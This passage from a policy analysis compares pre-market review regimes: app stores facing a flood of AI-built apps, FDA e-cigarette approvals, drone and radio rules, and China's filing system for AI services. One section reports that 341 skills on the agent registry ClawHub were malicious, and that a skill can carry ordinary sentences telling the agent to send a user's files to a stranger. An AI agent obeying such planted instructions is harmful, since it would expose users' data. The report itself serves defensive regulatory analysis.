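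Google also combines software and human reviewers. Google says it runs over 10,000 safety checks on each app in its Play store and repeats checks after publication. A separate program on Android phones scans installed apps, including those from outside the store. Many new individual developers must also test an app with at least 12 people for two weeks before publishing it. The test costs little money, but it discourages people from submitting dozens of apps to see which get through.

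### Twelve minutes per submission

At the time of the trial, Apple had about 500 reviewers for 100,000 submissions a week. If each reviewer worked 40 hours and did nothing else, that left 12 minutes per submission. The FDA's average 510(k) review takes 104 staff hours, or 520 times as long.

Submissions have since multiplied. The table's 2019 figures come from 9to5Mac's *App Store review process has over 500 human experts*, its 2024 figures from 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024*, and its 2025 figures from Apple's report. The last row is a yearly rate calculated from a weekly figure that Apple gave in October 2026, quoted in Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026). The final column assumes that Apple still has 500 reviewers.

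| | Submissions a year | Rejected | Share rejected | Minutes per submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4,808,685 | 1,747,278 | 36% | 13 |
| 2024 | 7,771,599 | 1,931,400 | 25% | 8 |
| 2025 | 9,100,620 | 2,093,244 | 23% | 7 |
| Autumn 2026 | about 19.7 million | not published | not published | 3 |

Apple has probably hired more reviewers since 2021, but its transparency report doesn't list the current number. Apple would need 1,890 reviewers to give each submission 12 minutes at the autumn 2026 submission rate.

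Apple could easily afford another 1,390 reviewers. If each cost $100,000, they would cost $139 million in total. That is 0.4% of the $34.21 billion that Apple collected from in-app purchases in 2025, an estimate from the analytics firm Appfigures reported in The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026). The judge in the Epic case took a similar view in 2021. Because Apple already reviewed every app, the judge thought the question was how much Apple spent on review, not whether review could work at that scale.

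### What happened when apps became cheap to make

In 2025 and 2026, AI coding tools let people build apps by describing them in ordinary language, a practice often called vibe coding. Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago who had never made a mobile app before 2026, made Stampa, which turns photos into digital postage stamps, in about a week. The Star reports that the app had 20,000 downloads and made about $3,000 in profit.

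App store review comes close to a natural experiment, because the cost of making an app fell sharply while Apple kept reviewing every version. According to the research firm Sensor Tower, the number of new apps released each year fell from about 890,000 in 2016 to 420,000 in 2022, then recovered to about 600,000 in 2025, up 30% from 2024. In the first half of 2026, developers released about 560,000, twice as many as in the first half of 2025.

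Some published figures differ slightly. 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps* puts the fall in new apps from 2016 to 2024 at 46%, but the article it summarizes, from The Information, gives 48%, which fits Sensor Tower's totals better. For 2025, The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple’s App Store, and Apple is fighting back* gives 557,000 new apps instead of 600,000.

A larger disagreement concerns the 84% rise that many articles mention. The Next Web says that it happened "in a single quarter", but it is a rise over a year. Sensor Tower counted 235,800 new apps in the first quarter of 2026, so 84% growth implies a starting figure of about 128,000. The figure for the last quarter of 2025 must have been higher than that, because the four quarters of 2025 averaged about 150,000 and AppleInsider reports that the number grew through the year. The rise from that quarter to the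 next was therefore at most about 57%.

Apple says it has kept up with rising submissions. In April 2026 it reported more than 200,000 submissions a week, with an average review time of 1.5 days and 90% finished within 48 hours. In October it reported 378,000 a week over the previous 12 weeks, with the average still at 1.5 days. It said minor updates took 14 hours.

Many developers report long waits for Apple's review. In a thread on Apple's own forum, *iOS app stuck in "Waiting for Review" for 11+ days*, one developer had submitted a first app on 23 July and was still in the queue, and another had waited 12 days. The heads of several game studios told Mobilegamer.biz in October that new apps and updates were taking weeks. One had five apps that had been waiting for more than a week, though Google had approved all five within 24 hours. Another complained of rejections that seemed automated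 and ignored the notes supplied for reviewers.

Both accounts can be true. If 10% of the 378,000 weekly submissions take longer than 48 hours, 37,800 submissions a week could prompt complaints. The average can also be short while new apps wait much longer. If 80% of submissions were minor updates that took 14 hours, the other 20% would have to average more than five days for the overall average to be 1.5 days. Apple told Mobilegamer.biz that it reviews updates to existing apps first, and that some new apps take longer because they need more scrutiny. One established studio had noticed no change in how long its updates took. It is unclear whether Apple's average includes time spent waiting for a reviewer to start.

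By autumn 2026 app review had not collapsed, but the delay had probably shifted toward new apps. Apple had responded by automating more of the work and blocking repeat submissions that didn't fix the original problem. In June it had also raised its standards for new apps (Burkhardt, 2026, *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood*).

Google's experience suggests that the number of apps alone doesn't explain the waits at Apple. According to Appfigures data reported by Digital Today, new apps in April 2026 were up 104% from a year earlier across the two main stores combined, and up 89% on Apple's store. New apps on Google's store must therefore have grown by more than 104%, yet the developers who complained about Apple said Google's review was as fast as ever. These developers were few and anonymous, so their accounts are weak evidence about Google. They also don't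 show whether Google reviewed the extra apps as carefully.

Few of the new apps seem to have many users. Downloads from Apple's store grew by only 2% in the first half of 2026, while the number of new apps doubled.

### What review catches and what it misses

Apple's reviewers reject many submissions, but most rejections have little to do with danger. Of the 2.1 million submissions rejected in 2025, about 1.35 million broke Apple's performance rules, which cover crashes and unfinished apps, among other things. About 151,000 broke its safety rules. Problems more serious than crashes also appear outside the safety category. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) counts over 443,000 rejections for privacy violations and over 371,000 for spam, copying or misleading users.

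The number of bad apps that get through is harder to establish. A former head of app review testified in the Epic case that the error rate was around 15% in 2015, though it is unclear whether that figure included good apps that reviewers wrongly rejected. In 2021, the Washington Post checked the 1,000 highest-earning apps, which were among the most visible in the store and had all been reviewed by Apple. It judged nearly 2% of them to be scams, which had taken an estimated $48 million from users.

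Some apps become harmful only after Apple approves them. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps, such as puzzles and calculators, whose makers had changed them after approval to commit fraud. If Apple's total of 166,899 removals includes these apps, they make up about a third of it. A longer first review wouldn't have caught them, because their makers hadn't yet made the changes.

In *The App Store review process needs fixing*, Lex Friedman (2026) argues that Apple wastes reviewers' time on updates from developers with long clean records while scams get through, including a fake version of the password manager LastPass. Updates do fail review much less often than new apps, which gives his argument some support. In 2025 Apple rejected new apps about 1.2 million times, while developers released about 600,000, so roughly two in three attempts failed. Apple approved about 7 million submissions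 in all, which leaves some 6.4 million approved updates against nearly 800,000 rejected ones, a failure rate of about 11%. (These rates are rough because they combine Apple's counts with Sensor Tower's estimate.) But if Apple stopped checking updates, a fraudster could submit a harmless calculator and add the fraud a week later. Randomly checking trusted developers' updates would save time while keeping the risk that such fraud is caught.

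Apple rejected 36% of submissions in 2019 and 23% in 2025, as reviewers had less time for each one. Patent examiners also rejected less when they had less time, so app reviewers may be letting more through because they are rushed. But the mix of submissions may have changed, and Apple's tools for developers may have improved. Google's figures are just as ambiguous. Google blocked 2.36 million rule-breaking apps in 2024 and 1.75 million in 2025. It says its defenses are discouraging bad developers, but the number would also fall if Google had become worse at spotting bad apps.

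Apple's rules forbid an app to download code that changes what the app does, since a reviewer can't examine features that don't exist yet. In March 2026 Apple removed Anything, an app that let people build small tools by describing them, after blocking its updates since December, according to its co-founder. Apple said it was enforcing an existing rule, not targeting vibe coding. The rule keeps review meaningful but excludes some useful products from the store.

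### Chatbot stores and skill registries

App stores mostly sell conventional software. OpenAI's GPT Store, which opened in January 2024, offers agent configurations called custom GPTs (custom versions of ChatGPT). OpenAI said at the launch that it would use both software and people to review them.

Two audits of custom GPTs reported very different rates of rule-breaking. In *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025), Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues used software to question 782 custom GPTs and judge the answers against OpenAI's usage policies. They found signs of a violation in 58.7%. *GPTracker* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) collected 755,297 custom GPTs and identified 2,051 (0.27%) that served forbidden purposes.

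The audits measured different things. Rodriguez and colleagues chose categories where violations were likely, such as romantic companions, and counted a GPT as a violation if it gave a forbidden answer when asked for one. They concluded that most violations came from the base model's behavior rather than from what makers had added. Rejecting such a GPT would leave the cause in place, but OpenAI could fix thousands of GPTs at once by changing the model. Shen and colleagues looked for GPTs that people had made for a bad purpose, which are much rarer and which a store can sensibly remove one by one.

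ClawHub, a registry of skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw, shows what can happen without review. OpenClaw runs on people's own computers, and in early 2026 anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill for it on ClawHub. In February, Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. All but six of those came from one campaign. Many had instructions to first install another program, which stole passwords.

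Within days, OpenClaw's developers let users report skills and hid any that more than three people had reported. They then began sending every skill to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, which blocks those it flags as malicious and rescans the rest daily. They warned that this wouldn't catch everything. A scanner can recognize a known virus, but a harmful skill may contain only ordinary sentences instructing the agent to send someone's files to a stranger.

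ClawHub had no pre-market approval, so the 12% isn't evidence that such approval fails. It suggests that a popular registry without approval can attract criminals very quickly, and that one group can publish nearly all the malicious skills when publishing is free. Checking who the publishers are might therefore remove more malicious skills per hour of work than reading each skill closely.

### What a store can do that a regulator can't

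Apple controls the iPhone as well as the App Store. The phone runs only software that Apple has authorized, and in most of the world the App Store is the only practical way to get an app. Apple says that in one month it blocked 2.9 million attempts to install or open apps from illicit sources. A regulator, by contrast, has to find unapproved products and take their sellers to court.

Apple can also act on suspicion. It closed 193,035 developer accounts in 2025, nearly all for fraud, and restored 499 after appeals. A government agency that did this would normally have to give reasons and defend them before a judge. Acting quickly protects users from scams that are already running, but a developer who loses an account by mistake has little recourse. The studios that spoke to Mobilegamer.biz asked to stay anonymous to protect their relationship with Apple.

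Another difference is the commission Apple takes, usually 30% of what users spend inside apps, or 15% from smaller developers. This brings in many times what review costs, but it also means that Apple earns money from a scam app until it removes the app. Users' trust is worth more to Apple than any one scam, so its interests mostly favor good screening, but it has no clear interest in deciding quickly on a small developer's app that will earn it nothing.

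Finally, a few minutes of review may be enough because review isn't the only protection. The iPhone runs each app in a sandbox, which stops it from reading other apps' data or using the camera unless the owner agrees. A flaw that a reviewer misses can therefore do only limited harm. The €50 refund limit on the furniture shop's assistant works the same way, as long as the shop's payment system enforces it and the assistant can't change it, but an open model on a criminal's own computer has no such limit.

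## What happened when e-cigarettes, drones and radio devices multiplied?

The FDA cannot block unapproved e-cigarettes in a vape shop the way Apple can block unapproved apps on an iPhone. When the agency had to approve e-cigarettes one product at a time, it received applications for more than 26 million products and authorized a few dozen. Most e-cigarette sales are now of unauthorized products. The regulators of drones and radio equipment also faced large numbers of cheap devices, but they coped better, largely by changing what each approval covered.

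### Twenty-six million products

Under the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, nobody may sell a new tobacco product until the FDA finds it "appropriate for the protection of the public health". A product is new if it went on sale, or changed in any way, after 15 February 2007. The act at first covered only cigarettes and a few similar products. The FDA announced in 2011 that it would add e-cigarettes but didn't finish the rule until May 2016. E-cigarette use among high school students rose from 1.5% in 2011 to 16% in 2015, according to *FDA Review of New Tobacco Products*, an FDLI article by Dennis Henigan of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which wants stricter enforcement. Henigan argues that the delay meant e-cigarettes were reviewed only after they were already on sale.

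In 2017 the FDA gave companies until 2022 to apply for authorization of e-cigarettes they were already selling. Health groups sued, and in 2019 a federal court in Maryland rejected the extension. The deadline eventually became 9 September 2020. Products whose makers applied on time could stay on sale for up to a year during the review.

E-cigarette makers applied for nearly 6.7 million products by the deadline. By March 2023 the total was nearly 26 million, and the FDA had authorized 23 products, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA* (2023). The totals are so large because each flavor, nicotine strength and bottle size of a liquid counted as a separate product. A company with 200 flavors, six strengths and five bottle sizes has 6,000 products. Offering every mixture of two flavors would add 597,000, and every mixture of three would add about 39 million more.

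One company applied for about 17 million liquids. Another submission covered about 4.5 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Regulation of Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems* (2025). Together, they account for about four-fifths of all the products submitted.

The table shows totals of the yearly e-cigarette figures in the FDA's *PMTA Acceptance Phase Metrics* (a PMTA is an application to sell a new tobacco product).

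| Outcome by September 2025 | E-cigarette products |
|---|---|
| Applications received | 26.6 million |
| Refused at the first check, for missing basic contents | 19.8 million |
| Refused at the second check, for missing scientific information | 5.2 million |
| Denied after scientific review | 1.5 million |
| Authorized | 39 |

About 94% of the products failed before a full scientific review. The FDA warns in *Tobacco Product Applications* that its counts are accurate only to within about 10%.

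### Volume, the standard and the border

Refusing an incomplete application takes little work per product. In February 2023 the FDA refused applications for the 17 million liquids in a single letter, because their maker had left out the required environmental assessments. But the FDA had received that submission by September 2021, so the refusal took at least 16 months.

Mitch Zeller, who then ran the agency's tobacco center, explained in *FDA's Progress on Review of Tobacco Product Applications* (2021) that some applications contained up to 2 million files, others arrived on paper or in duplicate, and staff had to type in many product details by hand. Spending even one minute on each of 26.6 million products would take about 444,000 hours, or a year's work for about 260 people.

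The number of applications is a weaker excuse for the delay in reviewing widely used products. Zeller put the best-selling e-cigarettes in a separate queue and took most of the others in random order. A court also made the FDA report its progress on certain major applications, chosen partly by sales. There were only 186 of these, but the agency took until July 2024, almost four years after the application deadline, to act on 185 of them. By September 2021, it had acted on 93% of all products with timely applications but had not authorized any e-cigarettes.

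Two subsidiaries of the tobacco company Altria sued in September 2026. Helix Innovations' *Complaint* (2026) says some of their applications have been pending for more than 2,270 days, although the legal limit is 180. It also alleges a backlog of millions. The FDA's figures imply that about 150,000 e-cigarette products were undecided in September 2025, but the backlog could be much larger if their total of 26.6 million is off by 10%.

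The FDA's strict standard would have kept approvals low even if the queue had been short. The agency weighs the benefit to smokers who switch against the risk that other people, especially the young, take up nicotine. For flavors such as fruit, it wanted a randomized trial or similarly strong evidence that the product helped smokers more than a tobacco-flavored one would. In August 2021 it denied applications for about 55,000 flavored products because they lacked such evidence.

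Sales data suggest that many buyers turned to illegal products instead. *Sales of Unauthorized E-Cigarettes in the United States, December 2025* (Schoute, Kittle and colleagues, 2026) used checkout records from convenience stores, supermarkets and similar shops, and found that 69.4% of e-cigarette sales by value were unauthorized. The share was 6.9% for tobacco flavor, 73.9% for menthol and 100% for other known flavors. The menthol figure shows that authorizing a few products in a flavor doesn't by itself make most sales of that flavor legal. These figures leave out vape shops and online sellers, and may count some relabeled legal products as unauthorized.

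Weak border control made the refusals easy to ignore. The Congressional Research Service reports that most illicit e-cigarettes are disposables, many of them made in China. When the FDA tells customs to stop a maker's shipments, the maker can change its name or declare the goods as shoes or toys. Only American factories have to register with the FDA, which proposed a rule for foreign factories in June 2026. E-cigarette makers also pay no user fees, so the FDA has to police them with money from other tobacco companies.

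Smuggling, however, can't explain the whole illegal market. According to figures from Schoute and colleagues, disposables made up about 59% of unauthorized sales, and nearly all the rest were refill cartridges. Some of the cartridges probably come from established companies with pending applications or court cases.

The enforcement record on e-cigarettes is poor. By February 2021 the FDA had sent warning letters to 30 firms. In October 2022 the FDA and the Justice Department asked courts to stop six manufacturers, and in February 2023 the FDA sought fines from four. Federal agencies have also seized imports. Sales of disposable e-cigarettes still rose from 4.1 million units in February 2020 to 12.5 million in December 2024, according to Truth Initiative's *The majority of e-cigarettes on the market are illegal*.

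The number of applications therefore accounts for part of the delay but little of the illegal market. More reviewers would have helped Altria, but they couldn't have kept out disposable e-cigarettes whose makers never applied. A looser standard would have made more sales legal, but might also have led more young people to use e-cigarettes. The illegal share is also a poor measure of harm, since 7.8% of high school students used e-cigarettes in 2024, about half the 2015 figure.

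### Toleration in place of approval

In May 2026 the FDA changed its enforcement policy, admitting in *Enforcement Priorities for Certain New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization* (2026) that it "lacks the resources to pursue enforcement against every product". Unauthorized e-cigarettes remain illegal, but the FDA generally won't pursue one whose application has passed the first two checks. Applications for flavors other than tobacco must also include the data needed to judge the product. This leniency doesn't extend to devices that look like toys or show cartoon characters. The FDA promised to publish a list of the products it tolerates.

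For products on that list, the policy works more like registration than approval, although the FDA can still refuse them later. In its *Complaint* (2026), filed in July, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids objects that neither check assesses a product's effect on public health. Altria's subsidiaries think the policy does too little, because it doesn't guarantee them a decision. At the end of September the FDA promised simpler rules for applicants, according to Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026).

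The FDA also ran into legal trouble over how it handled thousands of similar applications. Spencer Fane's *Fifth Circuit Determines FDA's E-Cigarette Review Standard Violated Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* reports that in August 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out several denials of flavored products. According to *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials*, by Keller and Heckman, the law firm that represented the makers, the judges found that the FDA had developed a fixed rule internally and applied it without exception, and that it should have published the rule and invited comments first. The same court had earlier accepted the FDA's test as "a balancing test, not a ban", according to the FDA Law Blog, so the law is unsettled. But a regulator that saves time by judging every application against one test may first have to spend a year or more adopting that test as a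 formal rule.

Approvals have become slightly more common. In May 2026 the FDA authorized four Glas pods, including the first flavors other than tobacco and menthol. PBS News' *FDA move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches into U.S. blindsides officials* reports that the new flavors are mango and blueberry, and that a senior official had blocked the decision in February even though reviewers supported it. The device works only after the buyer has proved their age with government ID and paired it with a phone. The four pods brought the number of authorized e-cigarette products to 45, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Authorizes Four New ENDS Products*. CBS News' *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says* (2026) reports that the agency authorized a new Juul device with tobacco and menthol pods in August. If the device and each flavor count separately,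 the total is now at least 48. The FDA's *CTP Newsroom* shows no further e-cigarette authorizations through the end of October.

### From drone exemptions to a general rule

American drone regulation also began with individual permissions. Aviation law required aircraft to have a certificate of airworthiness, which made little sense for a two-kilogram camera drone. In 2012 Congress let the government waive this requirement for small drones. In September 2014 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) granted the first commercial exemptions, to six film and photography companies. Each exemption covered one operator, specified the aircraft and the kind of flying, and required the pilot to hold a license for crewed aircraft.

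As requests for exemptions multiplied, the FAA began in 2015 to use a shorter procedure for those that resembled earlier ones. It had granted more than 5,000 exemptions by August 2016, when a general rule called Part 107 took effect. Congress had asked for such a rule in 2012, and the FAA had proposed it in February 2015, before granting most of the exemptions, so the rule wasn't simply a response to the workload.

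Under Part 107, a company can fly a drone without asking the FAA to approve that drone or flight, as long as it stays within fixed limits. As first written, the rule covered drones under 55 pounds (25 kg), flying by day, within the pilot's sight, generally no higher than 400 feet and not over bystanders. The pilot must pass a 60-question test, and the owner must register the drone for $5. By 2024 there were about 400,000 certified pilots, roughly 80 times the number of exemptions granted under the old system.

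The FAA still required an individual waiver for flights outside the limits, such as those at night. After granting thousands of these waivers, it issued another general rule in 2021 that lets pilots fly at night if they have the right training and lights. The rule also allows some flights over people. For all but the lightest drones, whether such a flight is allowed usually depends on how badly the drone could hurt someone if it fell. In one category, the maker must declare to the FAA that an impact would injure a person less than a rigid object carrying 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) of energy would.

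The general rule relies on pilots to obey it, and some don't. The FAA receives more than 100 reports of drones near airports each month. In January 2025, a drone punched a hole in the wing of a firefighting plane over Los Angeles after its pilot lost sight of it. Inspecting the drone more closely before sale would not have prevented the collision.

### One approved radio in many products

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates radio equipment, mainly to stop devices from interfering with each other. Devices that transmit on purpose, such as phones and Wi-Fi routers, need certification before sale. Private certifiers began issuing certificates in 2000 and have issued all of them since 2015. An accredited laboratory tests the device, and the certifier compares the results with the FCC's limits. For some new technologies, the certifier must consult the FCC first. Certifiers also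 retest a sample of the devices they approve.

Makers of radio devices choose and pay their certifiers, as medical device makers do in the FDA's struggling program for outside reviewers. Radio certifiers have been more successful, probably because a second laboratory can repeat a measurement of power or frequency and reveal careless testing. They also make the certification decision themselves, so the government doesn't repeat their work. Trust is still a problem, however, and in May 2025 the FCC voted to bar laboratories and certifiers controlled by hostile governments, noting that laboratories in China tested about 75% of electronics bound for the United States. Any proposal for private AI reviewers would also need to address whether the reviewers can be trusted.

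Many lower-risk devices, such as wired keyboards, emit radio waves only as a by-product and don't need a certificate. The maker or importer tests the device, keeps the results and names someone in the United States who is responsible for it, but doesn't have to send the FCC anything.

The FCC also lets makers reuse an approval. A company that makes an internet-connected fridge can buy a certified Wi-Fi module, install it as instructed and label the fridge with the module's FCC number. To qualify for full modular approval, the module must have its own shielding and power regulation and pass its tests on its own, outside any product. These conditions largely prevent the fridge from changing how the module transmits. A module that lacks shielding can get a limited approval, for specified products or conditions only. The fridge maker remains responsible for the finished product, including emissions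 from its other electronics. If 500 products use the same module, a certifier may need to examine one radio instead of 500.

Changes to a certified device fall into four groups.

| Change | What the maker must do |
|---|---|
| Emissions get no worse, as with a differently colored case | Nothing |
| Emissions get worse but stay within the limits, as a new type of antenna might cause | Submit new test results and wait for permission |
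| New software changes the frequency range, signal type or power of a software-controlled radio | Submit new test results and wait for permission |
| New hardware changes the basic frequency circuit or raises the rated power | Apply for a new certificate |

Tobacco law is much stricter about product changes. Helix Innovations quotes FDA guidance under which even a change too small to measure in the finished product makes it a new product, such as using a different antimicrobial agent in the paper around a cigarette filter. Some changes qualify for shorter routes, but e-cigarettes can rarely use the one based on comparison with a product sold in early 2007, because hardly any e-cigarettes were on the American market then.

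Certification doesn't stop users from changing a device's settings. In 2016 TP-Link agreed to pay $200,000 because Americans could select another country's settings on some of its routers and exceed the power limits. The furniture shop could likewise raise its assistant's refund limit after approval. Some sellers also ignore certification. The FCC fined a Chinese seller of signal jammers $34.9 million in 2016, but such a fine is hard to collect from a company with no American assets.

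### What AI shares with each

| | E-cigarettes | Drones | Radio equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of approval | Each combination of flavor, strength and size | At first one operator's flights, now mostly none within fixed limits | A device or module, with some changes allowed |
| How to measure the hazard | Trials and surveys of who quits smoking and who starts vaping | Weight, speed, height and force of impact | Laboratory measurements of power and frequency |
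| Control over distribution | Weak, with many illegal imports | Open sale, with duties on owners and pilots | Stronger for major brands, weak for some online sellers |

Like e-cigarettes, AI products multiply easily. An agent with ten settings that users can turn on or off has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible configurations. If each needed its own approval, one company could submit thousands of applications with almost no extra work. The risks of AI also depend partly on who uses it and how, which laboratory tests can't fully measure. An illegal model is also easier to import than an illegal e-cigarette because it doesn't pass through customs.

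The FAA's drone rules show how a general rule could cover ordinary uses of AI. A shop might be free to run an assistant without approval if it caps refunds, records payments and lets customers reach a person, and need permission only to operate outside those conditions. The FAA could base many of its limits on the physics of a falling object, but regulators know much less about which limits would keep an AI agent safe, especially one that can write its own software or deal with strangers. The shop's assistant may also hold hundreds of conversations at once with nobody watching, whereas a pilot watches one drone at a time.

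Radio is the closest match to AI's structure, because one base model can sit inside thousands of products, as a Wi-Fi module does. Graded rules for changes would suit AI too, since giving a chatbot a new logo matters less than giving it access to a bank account. But a base model has no equivalent of the module's shielding, so later instructions or fine-tuning can change how it behaves.

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, which gives it some of the power that Apple has over apps. Once people have downloaded an open model, nobody can cut off their access to it.

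## What does China's filing system for AI services show?

China has had something close to pre-market approval for AI services since 2023, so it offers more direct evidence about AI than medical devices, apps or e-cigarettes do. By the end of October 2026, 2,200 services and applications had completed its procedures. People add more models than that to Hugging Face in a day. The total could be small because the rules cover few products, because many companies ignore them, or because the procedure deters companies.

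### From test to filing number

Chinese regulators were collecting information on algorithms before chatbots became popular. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, traces the system back to March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose short videos. If an algorithm could influence public opinion, its provider had to file it with the authorities and assess its security.

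The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), issued by seven agencies, extended this approach to chatbots and image generators. The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not to models a company builds for research or for its own staff. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing only from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which roughly means services that could influence what many people think or help them organize. The Measures don't define the phrase further.

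A provider that falls within Article 17 first tests its own model. The main guide is a national standard in force since November 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It covers three things that a tester can count or check:

- Training data. The provider samples each source, such as a website, and may not use it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".
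- Answers. At least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of 31 listed risks.
- Refusals. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal content, and it must answer all others. Otherwise a model could pass by refusing everything.

In a sample of 1,000 answers, up to 100 could contain a listed risk and the model would still pass. The 90% threshold applies to the model's raw answers, and the provider can add filters that block bad ones, so users may see fewer of them than the threshold allows. Some of the largest providers, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard used to test their own models. CSET, the Georgetown University research center that translated it, doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so often.

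The provider then submits its documents through the provincial office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, the documents must disclose several things, including risk management, data protection, human oversight and how the provider moderates content. A product that also has a search or ranking algorithm needs a separate algorithm filing. The generative AI filing is complete once the national CAC accepts it, and the CAC then publishes the service's name. The provider must display the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's information page.

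Applications that directly call a model someone else has already filed go through a shorter process, registering with a local office of the regulator instead of filing nationally. If the furniture shop were in Shanghai and its assistant sent each question to a filed model, the shop would only have to register the assistant, assuming the rules covered it at all. If the shop instead offered customers a model it had fine-tuned itself, it would presumably need a national filing, because it would no longer be calling the filed model directly.

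### A filing that works like a permit

On paper, the Measures create a filing system rather than a licensing system. They cover permits in a separate article and give the regulator no express power to refuse a filing. They also set no deadline for a decision and describe no appeal process. Article 17 doesn't expressly require providers to file before launch.

In practice, large companies wait to complete the filing before they launch. Apple launched its AI features, Apple Intelligence, in the United States in October 2024, but they did not get through China's process until July 2026, with Baidu and Alibaba as Apple's reported partners. Tate (2026), in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, and the state-owned newspaper China Daily, in *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026), both treated the filing as permission. The CAC announced Apple's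 filing on the same day as those of six other phone-based services, including Huawei's and Samsung's, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. The July filing covered phones, and in November Apple completed another step to add tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

Companies wait because launching without a filing is risky. Under the Measures, the authorities can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked. Yin and colleagues say the CAC may take down unfiled services, particularly if they have many users or generate illegal content. They also mention that prosecutors charged the founder of Alien Chat, a companion app, over pornographic content the AI generated, though that case shows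 little about the penalty for failing to file.

App stores add a check that the regulator doesn't have to do itself. Yin and colleagues report that stores must now verify compliance before listing a service. Huawei's store has added a special review of filings and of labels on AI-generated content. Checking a filing number takes far less work than testing a model, and a store can immediately refuse to list an unfiled app. But app stores can't stop people from using unfiled websites.

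Filing therefore works as pre-market approval for prominent services. The local tier may be closer to ordinary registration, but neither the Measures nor the CAC's notices explain what a local office checks or when it can reject an application.

### How the numbers have grown

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announces new filings and registrations every two months. The 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The January–April 2026 figures come from two Digital Policy Alert entries, both titled *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The June figures come from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the latest come from the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The April totals and the July–August row are calculated from the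 other figures.

| Period | New filings | New registrations | Total filings | Total registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 446 | 330 | 748 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 | 796 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 | 868 | 530 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

Both tiers are growing, and registrations are growing faster. In 2025 there were on average 74 filings and 55 registrations every two months. In the two months to October 2026 there were almost twice as many filings and four times as many registrations.

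The national workload is still light. At the September–October pace, the CAC would complete about 800 filings a year, while the FDA received 4,151 510(k) submissions in 2025. China's record therefore can't show whether its method would work for tens of thousands of applications.

Updates seem to add very little to the work of reviewing filings. The latest notice reports a change to only one existing filing in two months, although companies update their chatbots far more often. Most updates evidently don't lead to a published change. The standard advises providers to retest a model after upgrading it, which leaves the retesting to them.

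### Why so few services file

The total is small partly because the rules are narrow in scope. By the end of 2025, Chinese developers had released more than 1,500 large models, about twice the 748 filed services, according to People's Daily Online's *AI applications gain momentum as China advances intelligent internet development* (2026). The gap of about 750 is not a count of illegal services, because one service can run on several models and a model that only factories or researchers use needs no filing.

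New generative AI companies in China far outnumber new filings. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports that 55,000 were established in those six months. In the same period, 240 services completed a filing and 163 applications completed a registration, together about one for every 136 new companies. Many of these companies probably have no product yet or sell only to other businesses.

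The rules' limited scope is a less convincing explanation for the low number of registrations. China has 955 registered applications and 1,245 filed models, but one base model can serve thousands of applications, so registrations should greatly outnumber filings. If each filed model supported just ten public applications covered by the rules, more than 12,000 would need to be registered. Either the authorities read "public opinion properties" very narrowly for applications, or most makers who should register don't.

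Registrations also vary between regions in a way that scope alone doesn't easily explain. Guangdong, the home province of Huawei and Tencent, had 47 by 20 April 2026, according to a headline on Yicai's June page. Shanghai had 211 by early August, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026). The different dates can't account for this fourfold gap, because the national total grew by less than 40% between the end of April and the end of August. Shanghai may have more consumer applications, or its officials may press harder for registration.

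The CAC evidently thinks some companies ignore the rules. In April 2026 it began a campaign against AI abuses, and failure to file or register was one of its first targets. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that by early July the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. That is almost nine times the 1,586 products that had completed either procedure by the end of June. But the campaign also covered missing labels, weak content filters and attempts to corrupt AI training data, and the CAC has not said how many of the 14,000 had failed to file. Unlike sales records for e-cigarettes, the figure therefore doesn't show what share of the market is unfiled.

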